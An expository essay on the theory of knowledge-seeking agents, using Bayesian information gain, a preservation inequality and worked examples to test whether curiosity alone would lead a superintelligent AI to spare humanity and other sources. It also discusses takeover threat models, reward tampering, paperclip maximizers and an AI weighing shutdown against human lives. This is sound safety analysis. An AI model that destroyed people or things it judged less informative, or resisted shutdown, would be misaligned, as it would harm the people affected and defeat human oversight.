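# Would an Agent That Seeks Only Knowledge Preserve What It Studies?

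## How a knowledge-seeking agent values observations

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical model of a decision-maker whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed one in 2011, and later work refined the idea within general reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent should act in a world it does not yet know. This goal seems to give the agent a reason to preserve whatever it studies, since it can't observe the behaviour of an animal it has killed or reread a manuscript it has burnt. The strength of this preservation argument depends on how much one more observation is worth to the agent and how it trades observations now against observations later, both of which the theory defines exactly.

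### Knowledge in place of reward

In most reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward with each observation, a number that scores how well it is doing. The best-known idealized agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a maximally intelligent reward-maximizer. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because it relies on a "teacher" to supply the rewards and so define its tasks. Orseau's own agent needs no teacher, because its goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible.

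Orseau also worried that an agent can fake its reward. He and Mark Ring had shown that some kinds of advanced agent would take control of their own inputs and feed themselves the highest reward, much as rats do when scientists let them stimulate the reward circuits of their brains. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he argued that an agent cannot fake new knowledge by planting it in its environment, because it already knows what it would be planting. He was not completely sure, but he suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

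A knowledge-seeker also avoids a practical problem. A reward-seeker must divide its time between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, and nobody has a fully satisfying rule for the split. A knowledge-seeker doesn't face this choice because exploring is how it gets what it values. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, lists this among the motives for studying such agents, along with their independence from arbitrary reward signals, but he adds that knowledge is an objective quantity only once someone has fixed the agent's hypotheses and starting probabilities.

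### Hypotheses, prior and posterior

In the formal model the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation, and the growing record of both is the history. An environment, for this purpose, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which rule is the true one. It has a set of hypotheses, each of them a complete rule of this kind, and a probability for each hypothesis. The probabilities before an observation are the prior, and the probabilities after it are the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

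posterior of a hypothesis = prior × (probability the hypothesis gave to the observation) ÷ (probability the agent gave to the observation)

The agent's own probability for the observation is the average over all its hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

Suppose an agent listens at a pond at night and considers two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Under the first, frogs live there and call on half of all nights, at random. Under the second, there are no frogs and every night is silent. If the agent hears a call, the probability of the frog hypothesis rises to 1. If the night is silent, it falls to 1/3, because silence had a probability of 1/2 under the frog hypothesis and 3/4 overall.

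The choice of hypotheses limits what the agent can ever learn. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives the example of an unknown number that affects the agent's predictions only through its sign. The agent will learn whether the number is positive or negative, but nothing more about it, however long it watches. Similarly, the agent at the pond has no hypotheses about newts, so it will learn nothing from them, no matter how many it observes.

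### Information gain

Sun and colleagues measure what an observation has taught the agent by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. For each hypothesis, take the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior, then average these logarithms using the posterior as weights:

information gain = Σ posterior × ln(posterior ÷ prior)

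Natural logarithms give values in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. At the pond, a call is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is exactly one bit, because it settles a question on which the agent's beliefs were evenly split. A silent night changes those beliefs much less and is worth 0.057 nats.

Aslanides uses a slightly different definition, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, where entropy is a measure of overall uncertainty. The two definitions give the same value on average but can differ for a single observation. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that there are frogs, and after one silent night it is only 82% sure. It has become less certain, so by the entropy definition it has lost information. The divergence, which can never be negative, is still positive at 0.031 nats because the agent's beliefs have moved.

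An agent that is choosing an action does not yet know what it will observe, so it needs an expected gain. It weights the gain from each possible observation by the probability of that observation. For the first night at the pond this gives ¼ × 0.693 + ¾ × 0.057 = 0.216 nats. Sun and colleagues show that the expected gain is always equal to the mutual information between the coming observation and the unknown truth. A standard identity puts mutual information in a form that is easier to read:

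expected information gain = H(observation) − H(observation, given the true hypothesis)

Here H is again entropy. The first term is how unpredictable the observation is to the agent now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is the unpredictability that the agent can learn from.

A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case with real noise. If the agent's prior is uniform, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally probable on the first flip, so the first term is ln 2 = 0.693. The second term is the average surprise that would remain if the agent knew the bias. This surprise is zero for a coin that always lands heads and ln 2 for a fair coin, and its average over all biases is exactly 1/2. The first flip is therefore worth ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 nats. Nearly three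 quarters of its unpredictability is noise that no knowledge about the coin would remove.

When looking back, the agent cannot measure how much it has learned by adding up its gains, as a reward-seeker adds up rewards. Suppose the first flip lands heads and the second tails. The first flip moved the agent's beliefs towards a coin biased to heads, a gain of 0.193 nats. The second moved them back, a gain of 0.265, which brings the sum to 0.458. But the agent's final beliefs are only 0.125 nats from its original ones, closer than they were after one flip. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with three possible outcomes. The sum of the single gains climbed steadily, while the distance from the original prior went up and down.

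Information gains do add up in expectation. Before either flip, the agent expects to gain 0.193 nats from the first and 0.137 from the second, since each flip is worth less as the agent learns about the coin. Its expected total gain, measured directly from prior to final posterior, is 0.330 nats, the sum of the two. Sun and colleagues prove that this additivity holds for any sequence of observations, and note that other measures of information may not have this property. The preservation argument depends on additivity because it lets the agent assign a single value to all the observations a thing can still provide.

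### Planning ahead

Additivity allows Sun and colleagues to write the value of an action as a recursion. Let h be the history so far, a the action and o the observation that follows it. Then

q(h, a) = g(a | h) + γ × E[v(h, a, o)]

v(h) = the largest q(h, a) over all available actions a

The first term, g(a | h), is the expected information gain from the action. In the second, v is the value of the agent's situation afterwards, assuming it keeps choosing as well as it can, and E is the average over the observations it might receive. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on information one step later relative to information now. The value of an action is therefore what the agent expects to learn from it immediately, plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to.

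With a limited number of steps left, the agent can plan by working backwards from the last one. On the last step, it picks the action with the largest expected information gain. On the step before, it picks the action with the largest sum of immediate expected gain and expected value of the position that follows. It repeats this calculation back to the present step. Sun and colleagues prove that no other policy has a higher expected total gain. The amount of information gained so far doesn't affect the choice, since it is the same whichever action comes next. The content of that information still matters, because it determines how much the agent can expect to learn from each action.

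Losing a source of observations affects only the second term. Suppose two steps remain, the unknown coin is the only thing left to learn about, and γ is 0.9. The agent can flip the coin by hand or use a machine that flips it, reports the result and then melts it. Both actions have the same immediate gain, 0.193 nats. After the flip by hand, the agent can flip the coin again, so the total is 0.193 + 0.9 × 0.137 = 0.316 nats. After the machine melts the coin, there is nothing left to flip, so the total stays at 0.193 nats. An agent that ignored the second term would be indifferent between the two actions.

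Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as a chance of survival, with a probability of 1 − γ at every step that something forces the agent to leave. They introduced discounting because the total expected gain can otherwise grow without limit. Even for a single coin, the expected gain over T flips grows roughly as the logarithm of T. Discounting does not always keep the total finite. They describe a world where the things to learn about become richer so quickly that the total is infinite for any positive γ, and they conclude that the environment's information content, or its rate of growth, must be bounded.

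### Two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent

The agent that Orseau described in 2011 sought observations that it had thought improbable, rather than maximizing information gain. In one version, the value of an observation was −ln of the probability that the agent had given it, so the expected value of an action was H(observation), the first term of the subtraction above without the second. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the entropy-seeking agent. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with KL-KSA, an agent that maximizes expected information gain. Leike calls KL-KSA the information-seeking agent.

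*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise. Only the entropy-seeking agent values the noise. For the first flip of the unknown coin, it counts 0.693 nats, while the information-seeking agent counts 0.193. For a coin that both agents know to be fair, the figures are 0.693 and zero. If no hypothesis contains any randomness, the noise term is zero and, as Leike notes, the two agents have the same values. In a noisy world their values differ, and Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that his first agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

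*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) makes the contrast precise with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play withholds that answer but keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes, so it learns nothing from play that it would not learn from inspection. The entropy-seeking agent still chooses play at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Viteri and colleagues also prove that total undiscounted information gain always gives a higher score to a strictly more informative way of acting, provided there are finitely many hypotheses,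 each with nonzero prior probability. The same is true of some related measures of belief change, including one that sums squared changes in probability, but not of certain other information-gain objectives.

The choice between the two agents matters a good deal for the preservation argument. An entropy-seeking agent could have a lasting reason to protect a noise generator and no special reason to prefer a living thing to it. The information-seeking agent values things for what it can still learn from them, which is much closer to what people have in mind when they expect a curious machine to be careful. Orseau and colleagues also proved that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

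Both agents are ideals. When the hypotheses include every computable environment, no program can calculate the agent's beliefs exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows only that a program could approach near-optimal choices by successive guesses, but could not detect when it had come close. Working systems use curiosity rewards that approximate information gain, usually as a bonus added to an external reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this arrangement.

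The approximation can be loose. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward computed from finitely many predictions of a sequence model, the type of system behind today's language models, matches expected information gain in every environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter present the ideal agents in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. A conclusion about what the ideal agent would protect is therefore only indirect evidence about a machine with a curiosity bonus, which also pursues other rewards and measures what it has learned less accurately.

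### Sources, flows and destruction

An information source is any part of the world that the agent expects to learn from through future observations. It can be as small as a coin or as large as an ecosystem. Whether something is a source depends on the agent as well as the thing, so a thing can stop being a source without being harmed. For example, once the agent at the pond has heard a call, it is certain that there are frogs. Because it has only two hypotheses, it has nothing more to learn there, and the pond is no longer a source for it even if the frogs are still calling.

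Destruction is any change that makes it impossible for the agent to observe a source again. Draining the pond would count, and so would permanently sealing it off from every instrument, even if the frogs lived on inside, because the agent's loss would be the same.

Three quantities describe what is at stake in such a choice. The first is the flow, g, which is the information the agent expects from observing the intact source for one more step, written g_t when the step matters. The pond's flow is 0.216 nats on the first night. On the second night it rises slightly to 0.220 nats if the first was silent, but drops to zero if the agent heard a call.

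The one-time yield, D, is the information that the agent expects to gain from destroying the source. If draining the pond would expose every frog, D on the first night would be 0.693 nats, because the agent would have its answer immediately. If the frogs could escape unseen, D would be smaller.

The last quantity is the rival yield, r, which is the information per step that the source's matter, energy or space would give in its best other use. If the drained basin could hold a set of instruments from which the agent expects 0.05 nats a night about something else, r would be 0.05. If a source takes up nothing the agent could use elsewhere, r is zero.

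All three quantities are in nats, so the agent can weigh them against one another. They are expectations based on the agent's prior, which can be wrong. An agent that is mistakenly certain it already understands a coral reef will assign the reef a flow of zero, and its goal will then give it no reason to preserve the reef.

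## The argument for preserving what is studied

An agent can add up what it expects to learn from an intact source and compare the total with what it expects to learn by destroying it. According to the preservation argument, the intact source wins. The argument needs six premises:

1. The agent values information and nothing else.
2. It gives substantial weight to information that will arrive in the distant future.
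3. The source will go on yielding information for as long as it exists.
4. Nothing the agent could have in the source's place would supply that information, or as much information about something else.
5. Destroying the source would reveal less than observing it in future would.
6. The agent recognizes all this before it acts.

If all six conditions are true, the agent leaves the source intact. The agent does not have to feel anything for the source or believe that it has rights. The source does not have to be alive either, so a glacier can meet the conditions as well as a whale can.

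### The argument as an inequality

The value recursion expresses these premises as a calculation. If what the agent learns from the source tells it nothing about the rest of the world, and watching the source does not stop it from watching anything else, then it learns the same things elsewhere whether or not it keeps the source. What it learns elsewhere therefore does not affect the comparison between keeping the source and losing it.

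Applied step after step, the recursion gives an agent that keeps the source for good the sum of all its flows, each discounted by one more factor of γ. An agent that destroys the source now receives D immediately and r at every later step. Keeping the source is better than destroying it now if

g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … > D + γr + γ²r + …

Here g₀ is the flow at the present step, and each later flow is averaged over everything the agent might have learned by then. At the pond, for example, the second night's flow is 0.220 nats if the first night was silent and zero if there was a call, so g₁ is ¾ × 0.220 = 0.165.

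Suppose a reef yields 0.2 nats now and 5% less at each later step, and γ is 0.9. The left side is then 1.38 nats. If destroying the reef would reveal 0.5 nats and its site has no other use, the right side is 0.5 and the agent keeps the reef. If instruments on the same site would yield 0.05 nats a step, the right side rises to 0.95, and the agent still keeps the reef. At 0.1 nats a step, the right side is 1.40, and the agent does better by destroying the reef than by keeping it permanently.

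The inequality compares only destroying the source now with never destroying it. Even if the inequality holds, an agent might watch the reef for fifty steps and then destroy it, so preservation lasts only if destruction never becomes the better choice. An agent may also spare the reef for now when the inequality fails, because it can watch for a while and destroy the reef afterwards.

Each premise constrains a different part of the inequality, and each is open to a different objection:

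| Premise | What it requires | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only information counts | Both sides contain nothing but nats | A second goal, such as an external reward |
| 2. The distant future counts | γ is close to 1 | Steep discounting or a short time horizon |
| 3. The source keeps yielding | The flow falls slowly or not at all | The agent learns nearly all there is to learn |
| 4. Nothing can replace the source | r is small, and the flow stops when the source is gone | A better use of the same resources, or records and simulations that keep up the flow |
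| 5. Destruction reveals less | D is small | Destruction answers questions that observation cannot |
| 6. The agent recognizes this | Its estimates of the flow, D and r are accurate | The agent overlooks or misjudges the source |

### Curiosity as the final goal

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked out the value recursion with Sun and Gomez, has applied the idea to AI and humans. In a 2017 interview in The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that machines smarter than people would be "super interested in us and their origins", at least as long as they did not understand life and civilization.

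Curiosity was only part of his reassurance. He also expected that in the long run the machines would take more interest in one another than in humans and would leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. When the interviewer asked whether humans might go the way of the Neanderthals, he replied that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them. This is weaker than the preservation argument, which gives the agent a reason to protect what it studies, because someone with no desire to exterminate frogs may still drain their pond to build a road.

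Elon Musk has made the best-known version of the argument. Presenting his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Shin (2023) reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that he added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* (The News, early 2026) describes a video in which he makes the same comparison between people and gas, dust and asteroids. If he is right, humanity offers a higher flow of knowledge than bare rock. But an agent deciding whether to clear the Earth would compare humanity with the best thing it could put there, which need not be rock.

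Musk came closer to the full argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why an AI would not find robots, or whatever it could turn people into, more interesting than people. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would barely increase the number of robots or solar cells, and "you would then lose the information associated with humanity". In the inequality, r is small because the agent learns almost nothing from one more copy of the same robot.

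Patel also questioned whether training would produce the right goal. He pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics, yet nobody would conclude that they should have had more power. An AI that is rigorous about physics might likewise have no particular interest in people. Musk answered that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. Earlier, he had pointed out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set aside protected areas for them. However, people have many reasons to protect chimpanzees, so the reserves are weak evidence about whether curiosity alone would be enough.

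Elon Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. He is right about an agent whose goal is to predict its future observations accurately, since an empty planet is easy to predict.

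The information-seeking agent has a different goal, since its hypotheses also cover the results of actions it never takes. Suppose it is unsure which of two rules governs human behaviour. If it kills everyone, and both rules gave the same probability to whatever it observes as a result, their probabilities do not change. The agent gains no information about which rule is correct, even though no humans are left for either rule to govern. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" fits either goal, so readers cannot tell from it which of these agents xAI would be building.

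The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* defends premises that Musk mostly takes for granted. It assumes a superintelligence that wants as much knowledge as possible, and tries to show that people would never stop surprising it. It argues that the shortest complete description of a human life may be as long as the life itself, and that the only way to find out what a system as complicated as a society does next may be to let it run. The essay takes this to rule out a perfect simulation as well. It gives the example of billiards, where predicting about the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

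The billiard table shows that a system can stay unpredictable, but it may not show that the system keeps providing information. If the agent knows the laws of motion and its hypotheses treat the tiny disturbances as chance, the later collisions are almost pure noise, which only an entropy-seeking agent values. If its hypotheses instead specify the position of every particle, each collision reveals something about the starting arrangement, so an information-seeking agent values it too. Human complexity therefore supports premise 3 only to the extent that the agent has hypotheses detailed enough to learn from it.

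Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the source would continue to exist where the agent can observe it. Shin made this point by citing the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

### Information as a means

*AI Needs Us?* ends by noting that knowledge also gives an AI more power than destruction would. This is a different argument, because an agent that wants power for some further purpose values information only as a means. The new argument replaces premise 1 with the broader claim that an agent will better achieve its goal, whatever that is, by understanding the world better.

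*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* develops this version in detail, though its author calls the essay speculative and asks for criticism. It treats learning as compression, in which an agent replaces raw data with the patterns behind them. Better patterns give the agent more accurate beliefs, which help it pursue any goal more effectively, so every superintelligence has a reason to seek new data. The author argues that simulations can't supply this data because they only generate data from patterns the agent already has. Most of the universe is empty or simple, and human civilization is the richest known source of the complexity the agent needs.

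The essay's test case is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. As it spreads through space, it might meet a rival that wants only screwdrivers. Some pattern in human civilization might help the paperclip maximizer win, however small the chance, so killing humanity would destroy useful training data. The essay also suggests that the AI would interfere with people as little as possible, to keep the data uncontaminated. It might even leave the planet unnoticed and keep watching from a distance.

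The author argues that growing power makes untouched complexity more appealing, and cites as evidence the environmental movement, the protection of Nicobar islanders from outside contact and the sterilization of Mars probes. The Mars probes are the best example, since contamination from Earth could ruin the search for Martian life. The islanders are a poor example, because people protect them largely for the islanders' own sake.

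In *Message to Any Future AI*, the philosopher and futurist Alexey Turchin (2021) addresses the AI directly and offers around 40 independent arguments for sparing humanity, whatever the AI's goal is. Several involve information. Each human being holds a lot of unique information, he writes, which may take few resources to preserve but be almost impossible to reconstruct. He also argues that an AI can later reverse a decision to spare humanity but not a decision to kill it. Turchin puts the chance that such messages would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%.

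The means version covers far more agents than the final-goal version, but it gives each of them a weaker reason. In decision theory, the value of information to an agent with some other goal is the expected improvement in its decisions:

value of information = (expected result of the best choice after the observation) − (expected result of the best choice without it)

The value of information to a paperclip maximizer is never negative if observing uses no resources, but it is zero when no possible observation would change what the maximizer does. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that studying humanity will reveal a pattern that raises paperclip production by 1%. The study is then worth 0.001% of production, and the maximizer will give up no more than that to keep humanity alive. An information-seeking agent would value everything it expected to learn from the same study, whether or not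 it could use it.

An agent that values information only as a means must also weigh it against its other needs. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* ranks information below self-preservation and treats humanity as safe only if humans pose no threat. Turchin thinks that for a young AI, being switched off would be a billion times worse than going without the atoms in human bodies, so he spends part of his message arguing that killing people is a bad way for it to protect itself. Curiosity as a final goal avoids much of this competition, but only if someone has managed to build an agent with no other goal.

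### Traps and single sources

The closest formal result to the preservation argument is a proof by Orseau and colleagues that their information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps. An agent can enter such a trap but never leave it, and can learn nothing more once inside. Orseau and colleagues designed the agent for any countable set of hypotheses, including ones that involve randomness, and for any prior.

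An equation in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) helps explain why. They prove that a plan's expected information gain is the average divergence between each hypothesis's predictions for the plan and the agent's overall predictions, weighted by the hypothesis's current probability. A plan is therefore worth something only if the hypotheses make different predictions about what it will reveal. Inside a trap, they all make the same predictions whatever the agent does, so every plan is worth zero.

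Zero is also the lowest value any plan can have for this agent. Agents with other goals lack this protection. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that universal reward-seeking agents avoid death if their rewards are positive but seek it if their rewards are negative, because receiving no rewards is better than receiving only negative ones.

Even so, an information-seeking agent will risk a trap if it expects to gain more information than it loses. Suppose it expects to learn another 3 nats, after discounting, if it stays out of traps. One available action would immediately give it 0.5 nats more than the alternatives, but might lead to a trap. The expected loss is 3 nats times the probability of the trap, so the agent accepts the risk if that probability is below one in six. It refuses a certain trap, because it would lose 3 nats to gain 0.5. The decision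 also depends on how much time is left. Leike, alone and with Hutter, analyses agents that count information only up to a fixed last step, and such an agent loses nothing by entering a trap on that step.

Losing a single source matters much less. If one reef accounts for 1% of the 3 nats, the agent loses only 0.03 nats by destroying it. The agent would not enter a certain trap for 0.5 nats, but it would readily destroy the reef for that much. It could then destroy a second reef and a third, gaining more information than it lost each time, without ever coming near a trap. Destroying a source ends all learning only when no other sources remain, so the trap result would keep an information-seeking agent from destroying the whole world but not from destroying any particular thing in it.

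Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Leike and Hutter report that the information-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, which means that the value of its behaviour eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable. But the best achievable is judged from the agent's current situation, including any damage it has already done. An agent that has burnt down a library can still be asymptotically optimal if it makes the best use of what remains.

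For agents that combine curiosity with reward, such a guarantee can even be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Inq, normally pursues reward but sometimes explores instead, with a probability that rises with what it expects to learn. They prove that it approaches optimal reward in every computable environment, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) then shows that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent that is sure to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The agent must keep experimenting to be sure of finding the best course in every such environment, and eventually an experiment destroys or incapacitates it. An agent that takes such risks with itself has no obvious reason to be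 more careful with what it studies.

### Sources the agent does not recognize

Every quantity in the inequality is the agent's own estimate, so the agent could still destroy the source if the first five premises were true but it didn't know that.

An agent at the pond that has heard a frog call expects to learn nothing more from the water, but it expects 0.05 nats of information a night from instruments in the drained basin. It therefore drains the pond, which also kills the newts. An agent with hypotheses about newts might have studied them for years, but this one had none, and it may never find out what it could have learned from them.

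An agent that is unsure what lives in a pond has a reason to preserve the pond, because there is something to find out. The danger comes from possibilities the agent has left out or barely considered, not from uncertainty itself.

In his interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber conceded that people have accidentally exterminated many species that they did not know existed. Most of those people were not looking for knowledge. An agent that seeks only knowledge would not want to clear a forest for farmland, but it might clear one to build a telescope and wipe out beetle species it had not yet discovered.

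An agent can also know what a source is worth and still not realize that its next action may destroy the source. Suppose it thinks a coral is equally likely to be sturdy, so that handling does no harm, or fragile, so that each handling has a 10% chance of killing it. After ten handlings without harm, the agent is 74% sure that the coral is sturdy. It has reasoned correctly, but if the coral is fragile, the next handling is as dangerous as the first, and only the coral's death would reveal the mistake. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes the same effect for threats to the agent itself, where surviving a risk of death makes a Bayesian agent more confident that its environment is safe.

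Leike and Hutter note that, in the long run, the information-seeking agent learns to predict the results of actions it has not taken. It should then be able to tell what draining a pond would do without draining one. But a pond can disappear on the agent's first day, long before it has learned this.

Turchin argues that a young AI should avoid irreversible actions because a more mature one may find uses for humans that are not yet obvious. Since nobody knows which information will turn out to be critical, he recommends that the AI preserve all of it. His advice is for agents that want information as a means to other goals, but it would suit a knowledge-seeker at least as well. Whether a knowledge-seeker would follow it unprompted depends on its prior.

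A very broad prior helps the case for preservation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, so it never entirely rules out that newts are worth studying. But the more complicated an environment is to describe, the lower its prior probability, and a possibility with a tiny probability has little influence on what the agent does.

After the frog's call, the agent at the pond might consider whether the pond holds an unknown animal, from which it would learn 50 nats after discounting. It can drain the pond tonight or first spend a night on a survey that is certain to find the animal if it exists. With γ at 0.99, delaying the instruments by a night loses the agent about 0.050 nats. If the agent puts the chance that the animal exists at 1 in 1,000, the survey is worth about 0.053 nats, so the agent surveys first. Of that, 0.008 comes from settling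 whether the animal exists and 0.045 from the chance of saving it. At 1 in 2,000, the survey is worth only 0.027 nats, and the agent drains the pond without looking.

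## What would be preserved: individuals, kinds, records or simulations

The inequality in the preservation argument compares flows of information and has no term for their source. An agent that could get the same information from another crane, a stored scan or a simulation would lose nothing if the original crane died. Under this argument, what the agent has reason to preserve depends on how well each substitute works.

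### One crane or any crane

Suppose an agent studies the pitch of cranes' calls. In its hypotheses, the pitch of a call is the sum of an average for the species, the amount by which this particular crane differs from the average, and random variation from one call to the next. The agent's uncertainty about each part follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. For quantities of this kind,

expected information gain = ½ ln(variance of the call now ÷ variance that would remain if the agent knew the answer)

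The first call has a variance of 3. If the agent already knew the species average and the crane's own deviation, only the random variation would remain, so the call provides ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats of information. Roughly 0.20 of this is about the species and 0.35 is about the crane.

Once the agent has heard one call from each of 100 cranes, it knows the species average well and learns hardly anything more about the species from a call by the 101st. But it still learns as much as ever about that crane, because it can't work out from the other birds how this one differs from the average.

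| | First call the agent hears | First call from the 101st crane |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the species | 0.20 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Information about that crane | 0.35 nats | 0.35 nats |

Although the agent can learn about cranes in general from any crane, it needs the 101st to learn about that individual. This gives it a second reason to keep the bird only if its hypotheses include differences between individuals. If they contain a single number for the whole species, the agent treats those differences as additional random variation and counts only the first row of the table. It can then learn as much from one surviving crane as from a flock, provided that crane calls often enough.

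An agent that wants to know how human memory works in general could learn nearly all of it from a sample of people, but an agent with separate hypotheses about what each person remembers has something to learn from everyone. An ideal agent that considers every computable environment has such hypotheses, since some of those environments differ only in one person's memories. A machine with a coarse model of humanity might need little more than a sample. A system that is the only one of its kind, such as the Earth's biosphere, is safer in this respect because the agent can't learn about that kind anywhere else.

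The agent might also preserve only part of a person. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply to Musk on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, he suggests, a curious AI might grow a trillion human fingers in vats and take little interest in anything else about people.

Even an agent with hypotheses about every individual may not mind losing one, because it values a nat about one crane as much as a nat about another. Suppose there are 1,000 cranes and the agent has time to hear 500 calls. Once it knows the species average, a first call from a new crane gives it 0.35 nats and a second call from the same crane only 0.20. The agent therefore listens to 500 different cranes once each, and it loses nothing if one of the other 500 dies. If it could listen to the whole flock at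 once, every death would end a flow of information that nothing else replaced. The inequality assumes this second case, in which watching one source never interferes with watching another. Individuals are therefore safest with an agent that has hypotheses about each of them and enough sensors to watch them all at once.

### Species that hold the same information

In *What to Preserve?*, the economist Weitzman (1993) measured the diversity of the world's 15 crane species by how much they differ genetically. On his measure, the loss of a species matters more if it leaves no close relatives, and losing one of several identical populations does not reduce diversity. He left open whether conservationists should count individuals, species or whole ecosystems. For an agent that seeks only knowledge, its hypotheses determine which of these it counts.

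After consulting crane experts, Weitzman gave the whooping crane and the Siberian crane the same 35% chance of disappearing from the wild within 50 years. But on his scale of genetic distance, the whooping crane is 29 units from its nearest relative, the Eurasian crane, while the Siberian crane is 107 from its nearest relative. An agent interested only in crane genetics would therefore expect to lose much more if the Siberian crane disappeared.

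Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, then asked how to preserve the most diversity on a limited budget. He compared each species to a library, with some books of its own and some that other libraries also hold. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) illustrates the result with two species, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with 1%. If the same money would raise either chance by one percentage point, it is better spent on the species that is already almost safe.

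To see why, suppose each library has 100 books of its own and both hold copies of another 100. Helping either library saves one of its own books on average. Helping the safer one also saves 0.99 of a shared book, because the other library's copies will almost certainly burn. Helping the endangered one saves only 0.01 of a shared book, because the safer library will probably keep its copies anyway. The totals are 1.99 books for helping the safer library and 1.01 for helping the endangered one.

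Weitzman also found that the best policy always spends the whole budget on maximum protection for a favoured group of species and leaves the others with the minimum. His ranking rule adds a species' distinctiveness to its direct usefulness or appeal, then multiplies the sum by the gain in survival probability per dollar. A knowledge-seeking agent would count distinctiveness but not usefulness or appeal. If protection used up resources the agent needed elsewhere, it would abandon some species altogether, regardless of their appeal.

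The search for new drugs gives a harsher estimate of what one more species is worth. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated how much a drug company should pay to keep one more species available for testing. In their model, each species has the same chance of supplying a given product, and a single success ends the search:

value of one more species = (pR − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

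Here p is the chance that a species supplies the product, R is the payoff, c is the cost of a test and n is the number of other species. The last factor is the probability that all the others fail. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson and colleagues used: a chance of 12 in a million, a payoff of $450 million, a cost of $3,600 per test and 250,000 species. On these figures, testing a species brings an expected profit of $1,800, but the company needs the extra species only if all the others fail, and the probability of that is about 5%.

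The extra species is therefore worth about $90 for each product the company seeks, while the expected profit from searching the whole collection averages about $570 per species. With about ten searches a year and a 10% discount rate, all future searches make the extra species worth about $9,400. Preserving one more hectare of forest in western Ecuador saves only about 0.002 of a species, so a company has reason to pay just $21 to preserve that hectare for drug research.

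Changing the probability of success would not make an extra species much more valuable. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, explain that if success is likely, other species will probably supply the product first, and if it is unlikely, the extra species will probably fail too. With the payoff and number of species above, and free tests, one more species is never worth more than about $660 per product, whatever its chance of success. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* illustrates redundancy with tea and coffee, which both contain caffeine.

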